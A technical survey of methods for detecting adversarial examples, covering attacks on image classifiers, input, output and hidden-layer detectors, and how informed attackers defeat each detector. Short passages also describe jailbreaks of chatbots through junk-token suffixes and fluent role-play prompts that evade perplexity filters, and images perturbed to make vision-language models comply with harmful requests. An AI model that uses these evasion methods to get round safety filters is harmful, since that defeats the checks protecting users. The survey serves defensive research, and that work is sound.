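# Detecting adversarial inputs from a model's hidden layers instead of its inputs or predicted labels

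## Adversarial inputs and what a detector can read

An adversarial input, usually called an "adversarial example", is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or an output the attacker has chosen. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Most experiments attack image classifiers, but *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) also lists attacks on speech recognition, language processing and medical imaging. A defender can try to make the model answer correctly despite the alteration, or add a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. Some detectors use the raw input, some use the model's output, and others use the intermediate values computed in the model's hidden layers.

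The standard example of an adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

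Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit inside a network typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. With 150,000 pixel values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its effects cancel out on average. The altered panda is dangerous because of the direction of the change much more than its size, which is part of why it is hard to spot.

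### The attacker's problem

Write g for the target model (the model under attack, which the detector protects), x for the original input, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered version. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker pushes it back up:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(g(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

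Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) state the problem in this form in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their account of both attack and defence on the same maximisation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. This version is untargeted, so the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attacker tries to make the model give a particular wrong label.

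A budget has to be defined with a distance measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ones: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Many experiments use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets all pixel values change at the same time, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

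Attack budgets are easy to misread when they use different distance measures. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs, has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of only about 1.74. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) test their detector under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 3.0, so their L2 attacker can move an image much farther from the original in L2 distance.

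Five attacks recur in the experiments on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one.
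- The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants.
- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients at all. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions and needs only the model's output scores.
- AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with Square Attack and an older gradient-based attack named FAB, and leaves the user no settings to choose.

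Plain PGD can fail without anyone noticing, so a defence tested only against PGD may have withstood only a badly tuned attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced these failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the model is very confident. They built AutoAttack to address these failures and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported, often by more than 10%.

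### Three places to look

A network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input:

$$g(x) = a_n(a_{n-1}(\dots a_1(x)))$$

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The layers between the input and this output are called hidden layers. Each one turns the input into a long list of numbers, and the space of these lists is called latent space.

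A detector can read the input x, the model's output, or its hidden layers. Anything it computes from x alone, such as the variance of the pixels or a measure of how improbable a sentence is, is an input statistic. *FeatureLens* (2025) presents a detector that uses such statistics. It extracts features from the image and passes them to a small conventional classifier, without using the target model's parameters. A detector that reads the output can check how confident the prediction is, or whether the predicted label changes after a slight rotation of the picture. The reason to read the hidden layers is that the attacker's tiny change to the input has to produce a different answer, so the change must grow somewhere as it passes through the model.

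*FeatureLens* says that detectors that read the input transfer better, while those that read the model are more precise but generalise less well. "Transfer" can mean several things here, however. A detector fitted to the pixels of photographs can guard a new image classifier without refitting, because it never depended on the old one, whereas a detector fitted to hidden layers has to be refitted for each target model, as Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) say of theirs in *A Few Large Shifts*. The method for building a hidden-layer detector can still carry over to other kinds of data, such as sound recordings, which have no pixels to measure but are processed by neural networks that have layers. Neither kind of transfer shows whether a detector survives an attacker who knows about it.

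Many detectors read from more than one of these places. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, argue that a detector confined to the input, the output or one chosen layer misses patterns that appear only across layers. Their method, JTLA, combines measurements from the whole network.

### Labels for fitting and labels for scoring

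In this literature, "unsupervised" means only that the fitting used no examples of attacks, and Aldahdooh and colleagues sort detectors the same way. "Benign-only fitting" is a clearer name, because an unsupervised detector may still need class labels. JTLA's designers call it unsupervised, but they fit it on ordinary inputs together with the true class of each. For each new input, JTLA measures at every layer how unusual the input looks among examples with the same predicted label, and then among examples of each class it might truly belong to. With ten classes, that makes eleven measurements per layer.

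A detector may need true class labels for fitting, the target model's predicted label for scoring a new input, both, or neither. Yun and colleagues' detector combines two scores that differ in this respect. Recovery Testing measures the error in reconstructing earlier hidden layers from the last one, and it needs no class labels for fitting or scoring. Logit-layer Testing also needs none for fitting, but it scores an input by transforming it slightly and comparing the model's new output with the class the model originally predicted.

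Vashagh and Razavi-Far use labels in both training and scoring. They train a second network, the verifier, on true labels and on attacks, and an input's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the target model's predicted label. Mumcu and Yilmaz's Layer Regression uses no labels and instead predicts a late layer from early ones, with the prediction error as its score.

| Detector | True classes needed to fit | Predicted label needed to score | Attacks needed to fit |
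|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA (Raghuram and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery Testing (Yun and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| Logit-layer Testing (Yun and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
| Layer Regression (Mumcu and Yilmaz) | no | no | no |
| Verifier (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring true classes is inconvenient because someone has to label the data. Requiring a predicted label is a more serious limit, because a model that transcribes speech or writes text does not assign its input to one of a fixed set of classes. A score built around the predicted class has to be redesigned before it can be used with such a model.

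### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector reduces what it reads to one number, the detection score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose five ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four attacks, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five ordinary inputs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses a second attack.

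AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate adversarial inputs from ordinary ones without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 17 of the 20 adversarial-ordinary pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

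Papers on detection emphasize AUROC, which can make a detector look much better than it is. In one test on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUROC of about 0.72 against an L2 attack aimed at the detector. At an FPR of 5% it caught 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by flagging one input in twenty at random. This can happen because most of the adversarial inputs scored higher than the typical ordinary input but lower than the top 5% of ordinary inputs, where the threshold has to be set. A detector that handles heavy traffic needs a low FPR, because at 5% a service with a million ordinary inputs a day would reject 50,000 of them.

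The choice of test inputs also matters. Following common practice, Mumcu and Yilmaz count images as clean only if the target model classifies them correctly, and as adversarial only if they fool it. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an attack, but it leaves out ordinary images that the model misclassifies, so the AUROC doesn't measure how often the detector would flag them.

Setting the threshold requires only benign inputs. Yun and colleagues score n held-out benign inputs, sort the scores and, for a target FPR of α, use the score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. With 999 inputs and a target of 5%, that is the 950th smallest score. This keeps the average FPR at or below the target as long as future benign inputs resemble the held-out ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so their decision uses the predicted label twice.

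### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker knows the target model but not that a detector is present. An informed attacker knows both the model and the detector and tries to fool both. Papers use different names for these attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call the unaware attacker "zero-knowledge" and the informed one "perfect-knowledge". Their "limited-knowledge" attacker knows what kind of detector is used but cannot inspect the fitted one. Yun and colleagues instead use "Limited Knowledge" for an attacker who does not know about the detector. "White-box" is also ambiguous, because it often means access to the target model only.

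The informed attacker solves a modified problem. In the version that Yun and colleagues use, with S for the detection score, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -L(g(x'), y) + \lambda\, S(x')$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer, the second rewards a low score, and λ sets the balance between them. PGD can solve this problem as readily as the original one. Readers therefore can't tell from an attack's name whether it was designed to evade the detector, and a detector that stops "PGD" may have been tested only against a version that wasn't. AutoAttack's standard form targets only the classifier, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far had to add a round of PGD aimed at the detector to make it an informed attack.

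Carlini and Wagner treat an attacker who is unaware of the detector as the weakest test, which any detector should pass. For attackers who know about the detector, papers usually report robust accuracy with detection, the share of inputs on which no allowed attack both causes an error and evades the detector.

### Why reject an input at all

Classifying adversarial inputs correctly would be better than detecting and refusing them. But when Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection schemes in 2017, they explained that researchers had turned to detection because no defence had yet managed to classify such inputs correctly. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, has since held up better than most defences, but it takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary data. A detector leaves the target model unchanged. Yun and colleagues add that the operator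 can adjust the detection threshold to suit the application, and can add a detector to a model that has already had adversarial training. Mumcu and Yilmaz favour detection because they consider deciding whether an input is adversarial simpler than the model's own task.

The benefit of keeping the original classifier and adding a detector can be smaller than it sounds. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's original classifier has an accuracy of 92.98%, while their verifier, which was trained on attacks to make it more robust, has 85.70%. Keeping the original classifier and using the verifier only to reject images avoids that loss of about seven points, but the combined system then refuses 5.55% of clean images. The classifier would presumably have mislabeled some of those images anyway, and a person can review a refused image, whereas a wrong label goes out unreviewed.

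There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector for changes up to a distance ε can use it to build a similarly robust classifier for changes up to ε/2. The classifier may take too much computation to be practical, so the proof doesn't provide a usable way to build a better model. But a claim to have built a strong detector implies a claim about classification that most researchers would find surprising. The proof applies only to detectors that work against every change up to ε. A detector that catches only attackers who are unaware of it may well be much easier to build.

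## Detectors that measure the input itself

Random pixels almost never form a recognisable photograph, so ordinary images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. Most detectors that use only the input are based on the assumption that an attacker's changes push an image out of that part. If so, a measurement fitted to ordinary images should give unusual values for adversarial ones, and the detector doesn't need the target model. The assumption is plausible and holds on some datasets, but it has been hard to find a measurement that still works when the attack or the dataset changes.

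### Weights on the rarest patterns

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, the principal components. The first components are the patterns along which ordinary images differ most, usually broad areas of light and dark. The last are patterns that ordinary images hardly contain. The test has three steps:

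1. Subtract the average training image from every training image, compute the covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of pixels varies together, and factor it as $C = U\Sigma U^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of U are the components, and Σ holds the variance of ordinary images along each one.
2. For a new image x, compute $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\mathsf T}x$. This gives the image's weight on each component, divided by the usual spread of that weight.
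3. Keep only the last entries of z. Their variance is the detection score.

For CIFAR-10, the detector used the entries from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards. For MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, it used those from the 700th of 784 onwards. Fitting the detector requires no labels or adversarial examples. Against FGSM, its AUROC was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Against an iterative attack with smaller steps, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet.

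Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to beat their own test by adding a penalty to the search for adversarial images that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They also report that every FGSM image on MNIST had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, which looks suspicious because numbers that large usually come from dividing by almost zero.

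Carlini and Wagner traced the zero to the black borders of MNIST images. They ran their own attack, without trying to evade the detector, and compared how heavily clean and adversarial images use each component. On MNIST, the first components showed no difference and the last ones showed a large one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, and the pixels around the border are almost always exactly 0. The last components consist mostly of those border pixels, and the final 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack brightens some border pixels slightly, and step 2 divides that change by the square root of a near-zero variance, which makes it large, so the test in effect checks whether the border is still black. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable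 difference between clean and adversarial images.

That seems to contradict the high AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The two experiments measured somewhat different things, since Carlini and Wagner compared average weights instead of the variance score, but the results probably differ mainly because the attacks did. FGSM with a step of 10/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to about 2.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to minimize the change, needed an average distance of only 0.17 against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in the same study. So the component test can detect an attack that makes larger changes to photographs but miss one that makes smaller changes, even if the smaller changes weren't designed to evade the test.

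An attacker who knows about the detector can change only the leading principal components. Carlini and Wagner produced undetected adversarial digits this way, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had searched for such digits and found none.

### Comparing whole sets

A single summary number per image may simply throw away too much. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried a more general test, which compares a set of suspect inputs with a set of ordinary ones and estimates whether both come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

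$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are ordinary inputs, y and y′ are suspect ones, and k is a kernel, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between inputs from the same set and 0.5 between inputs from different sets. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone produces. They declared the sets different if chance would produce one at least as large as they observed less than 5% of the time.

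They ran the test 200 times for each set size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs caught it. On MNIST, this took 50 images for FGSM and 100 for an attack that alters only a few pixels. An attack on a decision tree altered about one pixel per digit and escaped detection even with sets of 500. The FGSM changes were not subtle, since the budget of 0.275 allowed each pixel to change by more than a quarter of the full brightness range.

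Grosse and colleagues also applied the test to Android malware and to measurements of microRNA molecules in blood serum from cancer patients and healthy people. Sets of 50 inputs were enough to detect every attack they ran on either kind of data. The test therefore works on some data other than images, at least when each input is a fixed-length list of numbers. They acknowledge that FGSM is too easy to detect on the malware data, because it turns yes-or-no features into fractions, which a defender could spot without a statistical test.

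Whatever the attack, the test flags a set of inputs as a whole and can't identify which ones are adversarial. It also responds to any change in the data, adversarial or not. Mirroring the MNIST digits produced a discrepancy of 0.31, slightly more than the 0.28 that FGSM produced with a perturbation budget of 0.07.

Carlini and Wagner again used their own attack without trying to evade the test. The test found no significant difference between 100 adversarial MNIST images and ordinary digits. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with all 10,000 test images. A likely reason is that two ordinary photographs of trucks differ from each other far more than either differs from its adversarial copy, so the attack barely changes the similarities between raw pixels. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their paper conceding that attacks of this kind go undetected, though they require more computation.

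*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies the discrepancy test to features from a classifier's hidden layers instead of pixels, and reports that these features separate adversarial from natural data better than raw inputs do. The test still needs many inputs. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that such a test caught 91% of adversarial sets with 100 images, 78% with 50, and 59% with 20.

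They argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average of the features, while attacks often change how widely the features spread. USAD, a discrepancy test applied to hidden layers, measures that spread directly, along with how the features react to random noise. At a budget of 4/255, it detected nearly every set of just 10 images.

### Reconstructing the image

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, returned to single images. Their detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to copy its input to its output. After training on ordinary images only, it should copy ordinary images well and strange ones badly, so the copying error can serve as the detection score:

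$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert$$

On MNIST, Meng and Chen set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of held-out digits. Images that pass detection go through an autoencoder once more, and the classifier labels the cleaned-up copy instead of the original.

Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet detected or correctly labelled more than 99% of adversarial digits in nine of ten attack settings and 92% in the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the figures ranged from 76% to 100%. They include images that the detector missed but the classifier labelled correctly after the clean-up, so they aren't detection rates. MagNet reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

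On CIFAR-10, MagNet also needed another kind of detector. Reconstruction error works poorly when the attack is small, so Meng and Chen ran the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and compared the resulting probabilities. This helped, but it meant that MagNet no longer relied on the input alone to detect attacks on photographs. Feature squeezing, a better-known method, makes a similar comparison between the image and a simplified version of it.

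Attackers who knew nothing about MagNet could still get past it by using a different measure of how much they changed an image. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) used attacks that keep the total size of all pixel changes small, which tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

An attacker who knew the type of defence, but not its trained parameters, did better still. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and built images that fooled all of them. Those images fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.30 to 0.45.

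### Asking more of the model of ordinary images

MagNet's autoencoders were tiny, and a better model of ordinary images might improve detection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. By learning to remove noise from images, a diffusion model also learns which way to change an image to make it more probable, and how steeply the probability rises in that direction. This is the gradient of the log probability, which diffusion researchers call the "score" (a vector, unlike a detection score).

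An adversarial image should have a longer gradient than an ordinary one, because it lies farther from where ordinary images concentrate. Zhang and colleagues found that this is true on average, but that the length depends heavily on how much noise the image contains, and the two groups overlap. They therefore average the gradient over many noise levels, which gives the expected perturbation score:

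$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of ordinary images after t steps of added noise. Their detector, EPS-AD, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the new image at a range of levels, up to step 20 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and step 50 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. Estimate the gradient at each level with a pretrained diffusion model and average the results. S(x) has as many entries as the image.
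3. Compare S(x) with the same quantity for a set of natural images, using MMD with a "set" of one on the suspect side. For a Gaussian kernel the other terms are constant, so the score depends only on how similar S(x) is, on average, to its natural counterparts.

A simple example shows why the noise should be light. If ordinary images followed a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gradient of the log density at x would be −(x − μ)/σ², and an attacker's change δ would shift it by −δ/σ². Zhang and colleagues repeat this calculation with noise added and find that the shift shrinks as the noise grows. Their proof that adversarial images stand out also assumes this bell curve, which real photographs don't follow, so the evidence for EPS-AD on photographs comes from experiments.

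In those experiments, EPS-AD reaches AUROCs close to 1 against attackers who are unaware of the detector, far better than the component or discrepancy tests did on photographs. Its score doesn't depend on the target classifier, but it needs a diffusion model trained on the right sort of image, and Zhang and colleagues used one for CIFAR-10 and another for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues warn that diffusion-based detection is vulnerable to attacks that take the diffusion model into account.

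### Fifty-one features

The strongest recent argument for reading the input is *FeatureLens*, which reports that simple image measurements generalise across attacks better than a detector that reads the network. It reduces each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe how the image's energy divides between coarse and fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe brightness gradients, mostly as a histogram of edge directions.
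- Two describe edges and texture.
- One is an MMD-based distance from a set of ordinary images.

The best version classifies these numbers with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Unlike the earlier detectors in this section, it learns from labelled attacks. The dataset for each attack has 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 ordinary images, and 60% of them are used for training.

When the training and test attacks match, the XGBoost version is right at least 99.5% of the time. Another experiment trains the detector on one attack and tests it on others, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images derived from ImageNet. One comparison method, HSGL, is a hidden-layer detector that uses which units in the target network are switched on. Each average below covers tests on the three attacks not used in training and on a mixture of all four.

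| Training attack | *FeatureLens* accuracy | *FeatureLens* AUROC | HSGL accuracy | HSGL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.4% | 0.994 | 84.6% | 0.842 |
| PGD | 94.7% | 0.996 | 84.4% | 0.838 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.5% | 0.997 | 84.7% | 0.839 |
| DAmageNet | 98.1% | 0.999 | 85.7% | 0.858 |

HSGL does almost as well as *FeatureLens* on attacks it has trained on, scoring 98% to 99%, but loses about 14 points on new ones. This is evidence against the idea that hidden layers always generalise better. *FeatureLens* also catches Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of their CIFAR-10 results. Evidently, a detector that learns from 51 features and labelled examples can find traces that one unsupervised statistic misses.

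The AUROC stays above 0.99 while the accuracy drops by several points, which suggests that the features still rank images well but that a threshold learned from one attack is wrong for another. The experiment's description reserves DAmageNet for testing, but the results include detectors trained on it.

*FeatureLens* offers a proof that a linear boundary separates clean from adversarial images, but the proof uses a different boundary for each pair of images. A linear boundary can separate any two distinct points, so the proof doesn't show that one boundary works for all the images. The attacks in these experiments also target an image model, and their objective has no term for evading the detector.

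*FeatureLens* also detects images perturbed to make a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, comply with harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.8% when the perturbation was limited to 16/255 and 98.2% when its size was unlimited. The attack and the target model were both of a new kind, but the input was still an image. The paper leaves other types of input to future work. Most of the 51 features would have to be dropped for text, since they measure image properties such as edge direction.

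### Leaving images behind

The other image tests have the same problem to different degrees. Principal component analysis needs aligned inputs, where the first number always means the top-left pixel, for example. Sound recordings aren't aligned in this way, because a speaker may start at any moment. An autoencoder can reconstruct sound or text, but someone has to build and train a new one and choose a new measure of error. EPS-AD needs a gradient with respect to the input, but words are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts. MMD is the easiest to adapt because it needs only a similarity measure. For text, though, a useful similarity measure has to reflect meaning, and the obvious source for one is a language model's hidden layers.

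Text does have an input statistic of its own, perplexity, which measures how surprising a passage is to a language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given those before it. For n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is above some threshold. It works well against a common type of chatbot attack in which a program attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens until the model complies. The search doesn't favour readable text, so it tends to produce a jumble of unrelated words and punctuation.

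A perplexity filter can miss a short run of junk tokens if it scores the whole input at once. A request might have 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by 20 junk tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole request is only about 35, which plenty of innocent text exceeds, but the perplexity of the last 20 tokens is 5,000. A filter that measures short windows of text would catch them.

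Fluent attacks are a worse problem because they remove the high perplexity that the detector relies on. An attacker can search for a prompt that both works and has low perplexity, just as an attacker on images who knows about the detector can include its score in the search. Or the attacker can have another language model write the prompt, perhaps as a story or a role-play, and keep the versions that work. Against a text classifier, replacing a few words with synonyms may be enough. All of these read like ordinary writing, since the attack depends on how the target model responds to the text and not on whether the text is odd. The junk string, like the brightened border on an MNIST digit, is a by-product of how one kind of attack searches, and an attack can succeed without it.

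A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because it would reject many legitimate inputs before it caught a well-written attack. Part numbers, computer code, misspelled questions and text in languages the scoring model handles poorly can all have higher perplexity than such an attack.

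## Detectors that rely on the model's prediction

A slightly altered photograph or a fluently written attack prompt may show little trace of the attack, but the attack still has to change the model's output, so some detectors test the prediction. They may check how confident the model is, whether the prediction holds when the input is altered slightly, or whether the predicted class matches separate evidence about what the input shows. All of these tests assume that a wrong prediction caused by an attack is weaker than an ordinary one, but the reverse is often true for strong attacks.

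### Confidence

The simplest score is one minus the probability of the predicted class. Another is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. A detector built on either score flags inputs for which no class has a high probability. This assumes that an attack moves the input just across the boundary between two classes, where the two have similar probabilities.

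Goodfellow and colleagues' panda is an exception to this rule. The first score is 0.42 for the original photograph and less than 0.01 for the altered one, because the attack made GoogLeNet more confident. The same reversal appears in larger tests. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports AUROCs below 0.5 for three kinds of model against two iterative attacks, because the models were less uncertain about the attacked images than about real ones. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also found lower uncertainty under PGD on one of its measures, and scored its detectors twice, once treating high uncertainty as the sign of an attack and once treating low uncertainty as the sign.

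Whether an attack raises or lowers the model's uncertainty depends partly on how strong the attack is. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), single-step FGSM did not lower uncertainty below its level on clean images, while a two-stage version of PGD that also targeted uncertainty lowered it further than PGD alone. PGD can also raise uncertainty, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) found on attacked recordings.

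### Stability under simplification

The best-known test of stability is feature squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared a classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy. Their "squeezers" remove detail that a person would hardly miss. One reduces the number of brightness levels, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and another averages similar patches from different parts of the image. If g(x) is the list of class probabilities, the detection score is

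$$S(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

This adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when all the probability moves to other classes.

Suppose a model gives an attacked picture of a cat probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for frog. Squeezing the picture changes them to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the score is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50. For an ordinary picture whose probabilities go from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, the score is 0.12. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so their detector would flag the first picture and accept the second. They set thresholds using only ordinary images, aiming for an FPR below 5%. When they used several squeezers, they took the highest score because different squeezers undo different attacks.

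A squeezer has to disturb attacks without disturbing ordinary images, and whether it can do so depends on the data. Turning every pixel of an MNIST digit fully black or white lowers the classifier's accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. It also removes many attacks, since a change of 0.3 in brightness cannot flip a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the same squeezer disturbs so many ordinary photographs that the threshold for a 5% FPR is 1.9997, almost the highest possible score. At that threshold, it caught 1.3% of attacks.

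The best combinations of squeezers caught an average of 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, but the rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 21% of those from FGSM and 55% of those from BIM, an early form of PGD. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the older attacks were harder to detect, and suspected that squeezers work better on small changes than on large ones.

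They also tried an informed attack, on MNIST only. With no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded 68% of the time, often by making digits unrecognisable. When they trimmed the changes to at most 0.3 per pixel, its success rate fell to 1%. The defence is probably weaker than that, because they trimmed the changes only after an unlimited search. A search limited from the start might have succeeded more often. Randomising the black-and-white cutoff reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but an attack that considered three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

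### The direction of change under noise

Feature squeezing measures how far the output moves. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured where it moves when they added random noise to the image. They worked with logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Write f_y(x) for the logit of the predicted class y and f_z(x) for that of another class z. Their test works as follows:

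1. Add noise η to the image many times, and each time record how much z gains on y: $g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = [f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)] - [f_z(x) - f_y(x)]$.
2. Subtract the average gain for ordinary training images of class y and divide by its standard deviation. This matters because some pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, are easier to confuse than others.
3. Average over the noise, and flag the image if any class z gains more than a threshold set for that pair of classes.

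The test works because an attacked image remains close to its original. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. Roth and colleagues found that such images lie in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class, so a random step tends to shift the prediction back toward that class. The original class's probability rose faster than any other class's but never became the highest, so a test that checks only whether the predicted label changes would miss the shift.

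On CIFAR-10, the noise test caught 94% to 99% of PGD attacks on three networks, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it caught at least 99.6%. The class that gains most under noise is a good guess at the original label, and a second classifier trained on these gains restored accuracy under attack to 92.7% on the best CIFAR-10 network. The test did somewhat worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack, catching 91.6% at a false positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues thought calibrating on L2 attacks would improve this result, so the test may depend more on the expected attack than its design suggests.

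The test still caught 71% to 81% of adversarial images from an informed attack that averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) later reduced its detection rate to about 2% at a false positive rate of 5%.

### When the attacked image is the stable one

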